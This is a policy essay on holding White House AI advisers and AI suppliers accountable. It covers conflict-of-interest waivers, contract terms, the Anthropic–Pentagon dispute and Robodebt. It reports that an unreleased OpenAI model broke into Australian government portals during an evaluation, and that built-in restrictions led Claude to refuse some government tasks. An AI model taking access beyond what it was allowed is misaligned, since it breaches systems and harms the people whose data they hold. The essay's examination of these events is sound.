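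Dominic Cummings is the best-known British adviser to have defied parliament, though he wasn't a government adviser at the time. In 2018 a Commons committee summoned him to discuss Vote Leave, the campaign he had directed in the Brexit referendum. He refused, and refused again after the whole House ordered him to attend. In April 2019 the Commons formally admonished him but imposed no other penalty. Three months later Boris Johnson made him his chief adviser. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, so a witness who refuses to appear risks even less in Britain than in the United States.

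Ministerial responsibility was tested in May 2020, when newspapers revealed that Cummings had driven across England during the pandemic lockdown. Senior MPs questioned Johnson about it in a public committee session. He defended Cummings, who kept his job until November. In May 2021, Cummings gave two committees about seven hours of evidence on how the government had handled the pandemic, much of it damaging to Johnson.

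Parliament therefore got an answer within days from Johnson, the adviser's boss, and a much fuller one a year later from the adviser. Johnson's answer was thin, but he had to give it in person, which an American president never has to do because no committee can realistically make him appear. The argument that advisers need answer only to their boss is stronger where legislators can question the head of government face to face.

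### Protecting advice without hiding instructions

Most people accept that some advice should stay private so that an aide can warn the president about an unsafe model. A hostile committee could also summon the same aide every week to embarrass the president or wear the aide out. It is harder to decide how much protection aides need to speak candidly.

The evidence that occasional disclosure makes advisers timid is weak. In the Nixon case, the Supreme Court doubted that a rare demand from a criminal court would stop aides from speaking freely. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover studied Britain's freedom of information law in a 2010 book and found little sign that it had made officials' advice less frank, though they acknowledged that such an effect is hard to detect. Both findings concern limited disclosure, so they don't show what would happen if advisers expected to testify every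 month.

Letting advisers claim privilege question by question addresses most of the concern. McGahn's interview was private, with an agreed list of topics and government lawyers present, and he could decline to discuss other conversations with Trump. Committees that handle classified material could question Clayton in the same way about AI in intelligence work. Absolute immunity adds protection mainly against harassment, and a limit on how often a committee may recall the same adviser would address that while still allowing the adviser to be questioned.

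Protection could also depend on Joshua Fisher's distinction between advising the president and communicating the president's directives. The need for candour is a reason to protect advice but a poor reason to protect directives, because an instruction to a department is no longer advice. A federal judge took a similar view in 2013, when she ordered the release of an Obama directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely among agencies. Her ruling binds no other court, and some military instructions must stay secret for different reasons.

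The White House has applied a rule of this kind to itself before. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered the budget office staff who review new regulations to keep a public log of their contacts with outsiders. He also told agencies to identify the changes those reviewers had asked for. A president or Congress could similarly require agencies to keep a file on each high-stakes AI system, recording who in the White House asked for it, when, and what they asked the agency to do. The file would not include what anyone told the president.

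Advisers would try to get around such a log by telephone, which is how the adviser in the benefits example passed on the launch date. The rule should therefore require the person who receives the call to record it. If the deputy secretary had to write a two-line note about the call before signing, the note would be in her department's files, and an inspector general could read it without asking the White House for anything.

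## Advisers' financial interests and the rules meant to control them

The deputy secretary's note would record that an adviser phoned about the launch date, but not whether he owned shares in the company that supplies the fraud detector. American law deals with such conflicts of interest mainly through financial disclosure and a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, which covers White House staff and temporary officials but not the president or vice president.

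### What section 208 forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser can break the law even if somebody else makes the final decision. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the official's own, as do those of any organisation the official works for or is negotiating to join. Prosecutors need not show that the interest changed the advice or that anybody made money. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison.

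The contract for the fraud detector is a particular matter, and a rule aimed at a single industry usually is too. A policy that affects most of the economy is normally too broad to be one. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) also requires the matter to have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. An adviser who owns part of the fraud detector's supplier meets that test if he pushes for the contract. An adviser who owns part of a company that makes cooling pumps for data centres probably doesn't meet it if he urges agencies to use more AI.

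Officials with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter (recusal) or ask for a waiver. To get a waiver, they must disclose the interest to the official who appointed them. Before they take part, that official must find in writing that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the ..." of their work. The test is looser for temporary officials on advisory committees. The appointing official can certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict, so even someone with a large interest may get a waiver. Presidents have delegated these decisions to agency heads and, for White House staff and members of presidential committees, to the White House counsel, who works for the president who chose them.

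The Office of Government Ethics, a small agency in the executive branch, writes the rules on waivers and advises on individual ones, but it cannot block them. Anyone may request a copy of a waiver. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, argues that the office also has authority to investigate whether agencies comply with the ethics laws. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it rarely does. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 208*, a page of federal enforcement data, showed two prosecutions under the section for fiscal 2026. The low number could mean that most officials obey the law or that prosecutors seldom look for violations.

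### How the 130 days are counted

Special government employees may keep outside jobs, and a private employer may pay them for time they spend on government work, which would be a crime for most regular officials. Congress allowed this because the work is temporary. The government must expect them to serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter summarising the ethics office's guidance on how to count days of service. A day counts if the government pays the person for it or if the person does more than trivial work. An hour-long call from California with an agency would therefore probably count as a day, as would 14 hours of meetings in Washington. The 130-day limit applies to expected service, so exceeding it mainly suggests that the original estimate was wrong.

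### What David Sacks sold and what he kept

Trump named Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded, and said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Within days, *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) questioned how far his business interests would shape policy.

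NBC New York reported that he and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a White House memo. He told followers on X that he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began (Fortune, 2025). He also gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI.

He kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies through Craft, and such stakes are hard to sell quickly. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, granted him a waiver. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". On its face, the waiver let him work on rules for the whole industry but not on a dispute or contract involving one company.

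Warrington reasoned that the remaining stakes came to less than 3.8 per cent of Sacks's investments, according to a letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. A percentage is a poor guide to temptation when the owner is very rich. For example, 3.8 per cent of $1 billion is $38 million. The public could not check the 3.8 per cent figure because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential.

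A second waiver covered AI. In December 2025 an NPR report on The Public's Radio said that Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Jones's *Trump’s AI czar cries foul over New York Times report* gives the New York Times's count as "at least 449". Neither count measures the value of the stakes, and by 2025 almost any software company could claim some tie to AI. A few of Craft's holdings have a more obvious link to government. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, lists Anduril, Palmer Luckey's weapons company, which could gain directly if the Pentagon adopts AI faster.

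### The charge and the reply

The Times accused Sacks of helping shape policies that benefited his investments and his friends, according to SFist's *Trump’s Silicon Valley ‘AI and Crypto Czar’ David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were a sham without rigorous analysis behind them. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" because they permitted conduct that would otherwise be a crime.

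Sacks replied on his podcast that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He called the Times report a "nothing burger" and said he had debunked its accusations during five months of questions from reporters. His spokesperson said he had complied with the rules for special government employees, and a White House spokesperson said he had addressed potential conflicts.

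His claim about the cost is plausible. A regular official who sells shares to avoid a conflict of interest can usually defer capital gains tax with a certificate from the ethics office, but tax law excludes special government employees from this deferral. He also missed any later rise in the shares he sold.

Sacks's other defence was that the ethics office had approved his waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts. That is hard to reconcile with the cryptocurrency waiver. According to Warren, the memo said that the White House had consulted the office but made the decision itself. It also acknowledged that Sacks would be able to affect the value of his investments, and an official without a conflict doesn't need a waiver. In May 2025 Warren asked the office what it had recommended, but it is unclear whether the office answered.

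Sacks's interests, his waivers and his work on policy for both industries are well documented. That December, for example, Trump signed an order Sacks had helped write, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI and Google had lobbied for it, and the companies Craft invests in would presumably save on compliance too.

None of this proves that his holdings changed his advice. Sacks was known for wanting few limits on AI, and an adviser with the same opinions and no shares might have written the same order. Even Steve Bannon, who was lobbying against Sacks's policies, told NPR that his bigger problem was Sacks's judgement. Section 208 normally avoids arguments about motive by keeping the official out of the matter. When a waiver lets the official take part, outsiders have to guess at the motive.

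### How many days Sacks worked

In a letter dated 17 September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit. They calculated that he would have reached it on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. They counted 17 September as the administration's 167th business day, which is correct if federal holidays are excluded. The accompanying press release, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), gave it as the 166th.

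Those dates are the earliest on which he could have reached the limit, and they don't show how much he actually worked. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under 130 days, and the White House said it counted the days on which he worked as AI and crypto czar. Someone who worked every second business day would have served about 84 days by the date of the letter and about 125 in a full year. Sacks's account is possible, but it leaves a margin of only about a week, and one White House call a month from his Craft office could use up that margin.

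The members of Congress asked him to list the days he had worked and to say by 1 October whether he had taken meetings or answered emails for the White House while in California. By May he had not replied to a letter Warren sent in March, and it is unclear whether he replied to the members' letter.

Sacks stepped down in March 2026, after what Bitcoinist's *Trump’s Crypto And AI Czar David Sacks Bows Out After 130 Days* called a 130-day run. About 290 business days had passed since the inauguration, so if that figure is right, he worked on fewer than half of them. Outsiders cannot check the figure without the list.

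Sacks then became co-chair of the president's science council, NPR reported. Its members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Bitcoinist. A senior adviser to Trump reportedly said that Sacks "will always be" the president's AI czar, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. The council is preparing the risk study for the Super Intelligence Force. If Sacks serves on the council as a special government employee, the White House can apply the looser waiver test for advisory committees. His move to the council may therefore have made more of his advice public while relaxing the rule on his investments.

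### Officials closer to the contracts

Published reports connect Sacks to general policy more than to any particular purchase, but Emil Michael owned part of a company that was selling AI to his department. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives the dates from his ethics filings and the Pentagon's announcements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael declares a stake in xAI worth $500,000 to $1 million |
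| July 2025 | The Pentagon selects xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| 18 December 2025 | The ethics office issues Michael a certificate for the sale of his stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Michael sells for between $5 million and $25 million |

The headline figure of $24 million for Michael's gain is close to the highest the filings allow, and he could have gained as little as $4 million. The Pentagon says he followed the rules. Michael has said he took charge of the department's AI work in August 2025, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). That was after the first xAI award but before the second.

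He therefore had a stake in one of Anthropic's rivals while negotiating with Anthropic in December. He sold it seven weeks before Hegseth's deadline and no longer had it when he wrote the risk assessment. The dates don't show whether he worked on the xAI agreement or had recused himself. Whether he complied with Section 208 depends on that, and a record of his recusals would settle the question.

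Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, leads the White House's effort to build AI infrastructure, including data centres on federal land. He has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million invested in AI companies, according to an advocacy group's analysis in ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*. The Senate confirmed him after he signed an ethics agreement that let him keep those investments. His department denies that they influence his decisions. Lawyers told ProPublica that the holdings appear to be legal under section 208, but two of them thought he should stay out of decisions that benefit the industry. One cited separate rules, which carry no criminal penalties, against creating the appearance of a conflict of interest.

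ProPublica also found that 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses had financial ties to Nvidia. Many may own only a few shares and have nothing to do with AI policy.

### Keeping the expertise without the shares

Few people understand frontier AI without having worked in the industry or invested in it. If the government turned away everyone with that background, it would depend even more on what suppliers tell it. Sacks also had a reasonable argument for staying in Silicon Valley part of the time, since an active investor hears about new products early. But an adviser doesn't lose his knowledge by selling his shares. It will go out of date eventually, though probably not within 130 days of work.

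Full divestment is the most reliable remedy, and it makes most sense for people who choose suppliers or negotiate contract terms. It needs a deadline, because Michael sold about eight months after taking office. It can also be expensive, since private stakes may sell only at a discount. Congress could reduce the cost by giving special government employees the tax deferral that regular officials get.

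Recusal is less burdensome and works well if the interest is narrow. The adviser with shares in the fraud detector's supplier could stay out of that purchase, provided the staff knew not to take his calls about it. Recusal would not have worked for Sacks, because an AI adviser who avoided every matter affecting some 400 AI investments would have little left to do.

Publishing a monthly count of the days advisers work would cost almost nothing and would have answered most of the questions in the September letter. But an adviser can change a policy in an afternoon, so the count would do little about the conflict of interest itself.

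Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a stronger check in their SEER Act. According to Warren's office, the bill would have required the ethics office to agree before the White House gave Sacks a waiver. It would also have made his financial disclosure public and forced him to recuse himself from more matters. But the president can dismiss the head of the office, as Trump did a month before the cryptocurrency waiver, and appoint a replacement who approves every request. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to prevent such dismissals.

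A more modest rule might work better when the ethics office's director defers to the White House. Congress could require the White House to publish each waiver with the office's written opinion and the dollar range of every interest the waiver covers. The White House could still overrule the office, but a committee would know and could ask why. Under that rule, Warren would not have had to write to the office in May 2025 to find out what it had recommended.

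## What a government can answer for when a company controls the model

If the White House had to publish every waiver, a committee could learn that an adviser owned shares in the fraud detector's supplier, but not why the model flagged 900 honest claimants. The deputy secretary may not know either, because a private company trained the model and may also run the computers it runs on. She can explain only what her staff can find out and promise to fix only what the department controls.

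In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon held that it must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform, according to Judge Lin's summary in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). To make that decision well and defend it afterwards, officials have to know how the model behaves. How much they can know depends mostly on where the model runs and what the contract says.

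### Three ways to run a model

Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. In the simplest arrangement, the supplier keeps them and the government's software sends each prompt to the supplier's servers. A supplier can also give the government a copy to install on its own closed systems. Or the government can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it without the developer's involvement.

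| | Model on the supplier's servers | Fixed copy on government systems | Open-weight model the government runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The agency, and usually the supplier within limits set by contract | The agency and any contractor hosting the system | The agency and any contractor hosting the system |
| Who can change or withdraw the model? | The supplier, after any notice the contract requires | The government chooses when to install or remove a version, but depends on the supplier for a new one | The government; the developer cannot recall a downloaded copy |
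| Who can test it? | The agency, by sending prompts; the supplier can also look inside | The agency and its contractors, before each installation, mostly by studying outputs | The agency or any outside expert, including by examining the weights |
| Who can investigate a failure? | The supplier holds much of the evidence | The agency has the prompts and outputs; the supplier knows how it trained the model | The agency, often without the training data or any help from the developer |

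Suppose the fraud detector runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier replaces the model. Within days, the detector is flagging twice as many claims. Staff can no longer run last month's files through the old model, so they can't easily tell whether the increase comes from the claims or the new model. With a fixed copy of the old model, they could rerun those files and compare the results.

An open-weight model gives the department the most control, so the department has the fewest excuses when something goes wrong. If its engineers retrain the model on old fraud cases, the department becomes a developer and has to answer for that training as well. It also needs engineers who can do this work, and the most capable models are usually closed.

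### How the Pentagon ran Claude Gov

The Pentagon used Claude Gov as a fixed copy. Defence and intelligence agencies first got Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to Judge Lin's March ruling, which a forum user posted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. From March 2025, the Pentagon accessed Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

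Anthropic's role ended when it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to Lin's August order, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after that. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

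An installed copy of Claude stays the same until someone replaces it. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to change it. Before each new model went into use, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested its security and behaviour. They gave it prompts that imitated real work, then compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, although it responded to the Pentagon's feedback.

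Most of these details come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government offered no evidence against his account, and its lawyers used his description of the testing in their argument. Lin added that she would have reached the same conclusion without the declaration.

His account addresses one fear in Emil Michael's risk assessment, that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. A copy that nobody can update cannot drift in that way. His account is less reassuring about a flaw already in a new version when it arrives. Lin noted that the government's record never explained why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a flaw. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That damaged its case against Anthropic, but it also means the Pentagon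 faces the same risk of hidden flaws in every closed model it has bought since.

If Claude Gov had mistranslated an intercepted message, Pentagon officials could have found the prompt, run it again and said who had approved that version for use, but they could not have explained from their own records why the model made the mistake. Anthropic would not have known about the error unless someone told it.

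### What the appeals court saw in the same model

Lin focused mainly on what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit majority paid more attention to what the company had done beforehand. Its opinion describes how Anthropic disables certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", written principles that include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

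A model trained this way still reflects its maker's judgement when it runs on a closed network. The majority treated that training as a way of manipulating the product, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that misidentifies the opinion's author, so its details need some caution.

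The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic could not intervene in a running copy of Claude Gov, but its earlier choices could still make that copy refuse a request. Testing reduces the risk of such refusals but does not remove it. An officer might be able to tell an inquiry that the model refused 3 of 5,000 test prompts, yet have no idea why it refused the request under investigation.

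### Contract terms that let officials answer

An agency can get some of the missing knowledge by asking for it in the contract. The main civilian rules on buying AI are in OMB's memorandum M-25-22, which Russell Vought issued in April 2025 together with his memorandum on using AI. M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to Claude Gov. The General Services Administration's draft clause of March 2026, which would stop models from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies, also includes several duties to inform the government. It is unclear whether the agency has finalized the clause.

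First, the benefits department should be able to test the model on its own closed cases before it signs a contract, and again before each new version. M-25-22 encourages agencies to test what suppliers propose and directs them to write contracts that allow regular monitoring. The draft clause would let the government run its own tests.

An agency needs notice of changes to know when to run those tests. M-25-22 calls for suppliers to tell the agency before they add new AI features or components, but a supplier might argue that retraining an existing model adds neither. A better contract term would require notice of any change that could alter results, and would require the supplier to keep the old version running long enough for staff to test both versions on the same files. NSPM-11 already requires this kind of control over models in national security systems.

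Logs matter most when something has gone wrong. For each flagged claim, the department needs a record of the file given to the model, the model version, the score and what staff did next. M-25-22 largely leaves such details to the agency. The contract should specify who keeps the logs and for how long, because a supplier that deletes them after 30 days destroys evidence before most claimants finish their appeals.

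Incident reporting covers problems that the supplier sees first, perhaps at another customer. The draft clause would give suppliers 72 hours to report a security incident. A model can flag the wrong people without a security incident, so the department would need to separately require suppliers to report serious errors.

For most negotiated federal contracts, a statute already lets the Government Accountability Office examine supplier records that directly relate to the contract. Congress mainly had costs and payments in mind, so an auditor might have to argue that internal test results count. A contract clause naming test results, logs and incident files would prevent that argument. The clause could also let the supplier give these records to the inspector general and the relevant committees, with cleared staff handling classified work. Without that permission, a company may reasonably reply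 that its customer has to approve the disclosure.

M-25-22's strongest provisions concern the right to switch suppliers. It tells agencies to seek data and models they can move elsewhere, help with the handover, clear licences and transparent prices. In the benefits department, the test files may matter more than any of these, because without them staff could replace the fraud detector but would have trouble showing that the new one was better.

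Meeting all these terms costs money, and a small supplier may not be able to afford to keep two versions running or staff an incident desk. A long list of duties could therefore leave only the biggest companies bidding. The department could reasonably ask for less when it buys a tool that summarises meetings, but it has little excuse for omitting the terms when the model can stop people's income.

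### What suppliers may keep secret

Even if the department gets all this information, it may not be free to publish it. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company gives the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use, ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Federal employees also commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority.

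Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A rival could copy a training method, and a fraudster could use a detailed account of the model's weak points. In a 2025 order on ideological bias in language models, Trump told officials to avoid demanding weights and similarly sensitive technical data where practicable.

A dispute in Houston shows how a court can protect people affected by a company's software without making the company reveal its trade secrets. The school district scored teachers with software from the company SAS, which kept its formulas confidential, and teachers with poor scores could lose their jobs. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that if secrecy made a fair hearing impossible, the district should give up its policy of using the scores this way rather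 than the company having to disclose its formulas. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

Claimants in the benefits example would need to know which facts in their file led to the flag and have a chance to correct them, but they wouldn't need the weights either. The public would need error rates. The exemption covers information the government obtains from outside, so the department can more easily publish results from tests its own staff ran, which is another reason to run them. The act also doesn't give an agency any right to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can read a supplier's documents in confidence.

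### How hard it was to stop using Claude

A right to switch is of little use to an agency that can't manage without the model. The removal of Claude gives some evidence of how much agencies depended on it. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended on 1 September. When the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that the decision would let the Pentagon continue removing Claude, which suggests that the removal was unfinished. The delay may have had legal as well as technical causes, because Lin had blocked one of the two designations since the spring.

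Civilian agencies moved faster. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week, according to Lin. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives. The agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. An office can replace a chat assistant in days, but removing a model that is part of a project stops the project.

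Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, after Lin's first ruling. It also reports that government lawyers conceded in Lin's court that the designation before her would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The Pentagon's order of 5 March is broader and forbids contractors to use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but to enforce it the Pentagon has to know which tools thousands of programmers use.

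On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that, besides the National Security Agency's involvement, NASA was starting to deploy the model and OMB was preparing rules for other agencies to follow. The government gave her no evidence to explain why it wanted to work with a company it had called an intolerable risk.

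The most likely explanation is that Mythos could do something agencies badly wanted and few other models could do. Two weaker explanations are that Anthropic committed resources to the security work at no cost to national security customers, and that officials in different agencies may have disagreed with Hegseth. Whatever the reason, a government that needs a supplier this much will find it hard to punish the supplier for withholding a log or ignoring a notice period.

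Dependence on one company's model also weakens the bodies that oversee officials. An inspector general might recommend suspending a faulty model, and the department might reply that it will have no substitute for six months. A department can prepare by testing a second model on the same files and practicing the switch once a year. This would mean paying for capacity it may never use, as it already does for backup power.

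### When legislators question the supplier

Legislators can also question the company directly. An Australian parliamentary committee did so in Sydney on 6 October 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into several government websites. The government had not deployed that model, so the hearing was about a company's conduct rather than a minister's decision to use AI. It still indicates what a legislature can get from a supplier.

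The model got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the model reached non-public statistics on 18 June, during an evaluation. OpenAI found out in August while reviewing its training incidents. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks later.

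The committee, whose 12 members come from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents, questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. He said the company had not gone directly to ministers because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical people, and that this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI also admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

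Kwon made several commitments that the committee can check later. OpenAI would immediately notify anyone affected, even if its information was incomplete. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, and had used this monitoring to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Kwon said it would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

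Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before the Australian committee, which has no practical way to compel someone who lives in the United States. OpenAI could not give a final count of breaches because it was still reviewing old tests. It said the model had reached no personal health records, but it is unclear whether the committee saw logs that could confirm this. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, but the members had to take his word for it.

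Even so, they questioned a senior executive less than four weeks after the government received the email. American committees spent two years trying to question Harriet Miers and Don McGahn. A company's officers cannot claim to be extensions of the president, and they usually want to keep the government as a customer. But US federal contractors must now alert the White House when Congress questions them about their government work, which may make them less forthcoming.

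### Someone else to blame

Giving suppliers more duties could bring back the problem of many hands by giving officials a new excuse. If the contract requires the supplier to test the model and report its errors, the deputy secretary can cite it to tell her committee that the supplier failed and that she relied on the supplier in good faith. The supplier can cite the same contract to argue that it only provided a score and that the department stopped the payments.

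The Australian case gives the objection some support. Reports of the hearing focused mostly on OpenAI's apology, and the company deserved the criticism. But the model had got into a government portal, and only Australian officials could explain how well they had protected the portal and whether they had noticed anything before OpenAI's email. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra too. A committee that had heard only from OpenAI might have missed them.

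How much a department can answer for depends largely on which duties the supplier takes on. If the contract has the supplier certify that a fraud detector is safe, the department has less reason to keep checking it. The same is true if the supplier promises to cover the department's losses, because a wrong decision then costs the department less. Duties to inform the department have the opposite effect. If the supplier warned in writing that the new version flagged more people with irregular incomes, the deputy secretary can hardly say she had no way of knowing.

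The contract can name the official who receives each notice and has to reply to it. A committee can call the supplier and that official to the same session, so that each can challenge the other's account. The supplier has to explain why if a notice never came, and the deputy secretary has to explain why if it came and nobody acted on it.

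## Does accountability lead to better decisions?

A deputy secretary who expects a committee to question her about a supplier's warning may read the warning more carefully. She may also ask a lawyer to draft a reply that commits her to nothing. Psychologists have studied both reactions for more than 40 years, mostly in students making much smaller decisions than hers.

### What the experiments found

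In an experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. People who knew before reading that they would have to justify it largely avoided this mistake. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help.

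*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the best-known review of this research, concluded that people think most carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and asks how people reached their decision instead of looking only at the result. People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know, which takes less effort. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

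Tetlock told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that accountability almost always changes how people decide, "but it's not always good". For example, he and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts mixed with irrelevant ones. Those who had to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant facts more weight, apparently because they were trying to use every fact they were given. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance reviews.

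Most of this research was done in laboratories, but *Do the Right Thing* tested advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) summarised 266 experiments for scholars of government. The experiments measure such different things that an average effect would mean little.

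In a 2000 experiment closer to the use of AI, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong advice. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of those problems and followed the wrong advice less often. This suggests that the person reading a fraud detector's output will check it better if they will have to answer for whether their decisions were right, and not just for how many files they cleared.

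Economists have measured how accountability affects real officials, though they have mainly looked at theft. Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He told some villages in advance that government auditors were certain to check their spending, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The share of money that went missing fell by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings about the spending had little effect on average. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who could not. That supports the worry about presidents in their final term, although the two groups of mayors may have differed in other ways.

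An auditor can recognise the theft of road money because everyone agrees it is wrong, but it is much harder to say what a good decision about a frontier model would have been. No study in this literature measures senior advisers making such decisions. By Lerner and Tetlock's criteria, accountability seems unlikely to improve an adviser's decisions, because he answers to a president whose views he usually knows, often after he has publicly taken a side.

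### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the system spread the yearly earnings evenly over the fortnights, although the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each one. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, this averaging would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and she would appear to have hidden income while unemployed.

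Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could get payslips from employers. By late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 letters a week. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it a "crude and cruel mechanism" in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and described how often lawyers and others had warned the government.

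| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services said averaging might not fit the law | The department did not show the advice to the ombudsman until he pressed for it in 2017 |
| February 2015 | A briefing told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation | The later cabinet proposal left out averaging and said no legislation was needed |
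| December 2016 | The main body for welfare charities wrote to the responsible minister about false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Officials corrected those cases and carried on; the rulings were unpublished |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | The department never had the advice finalised |
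| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

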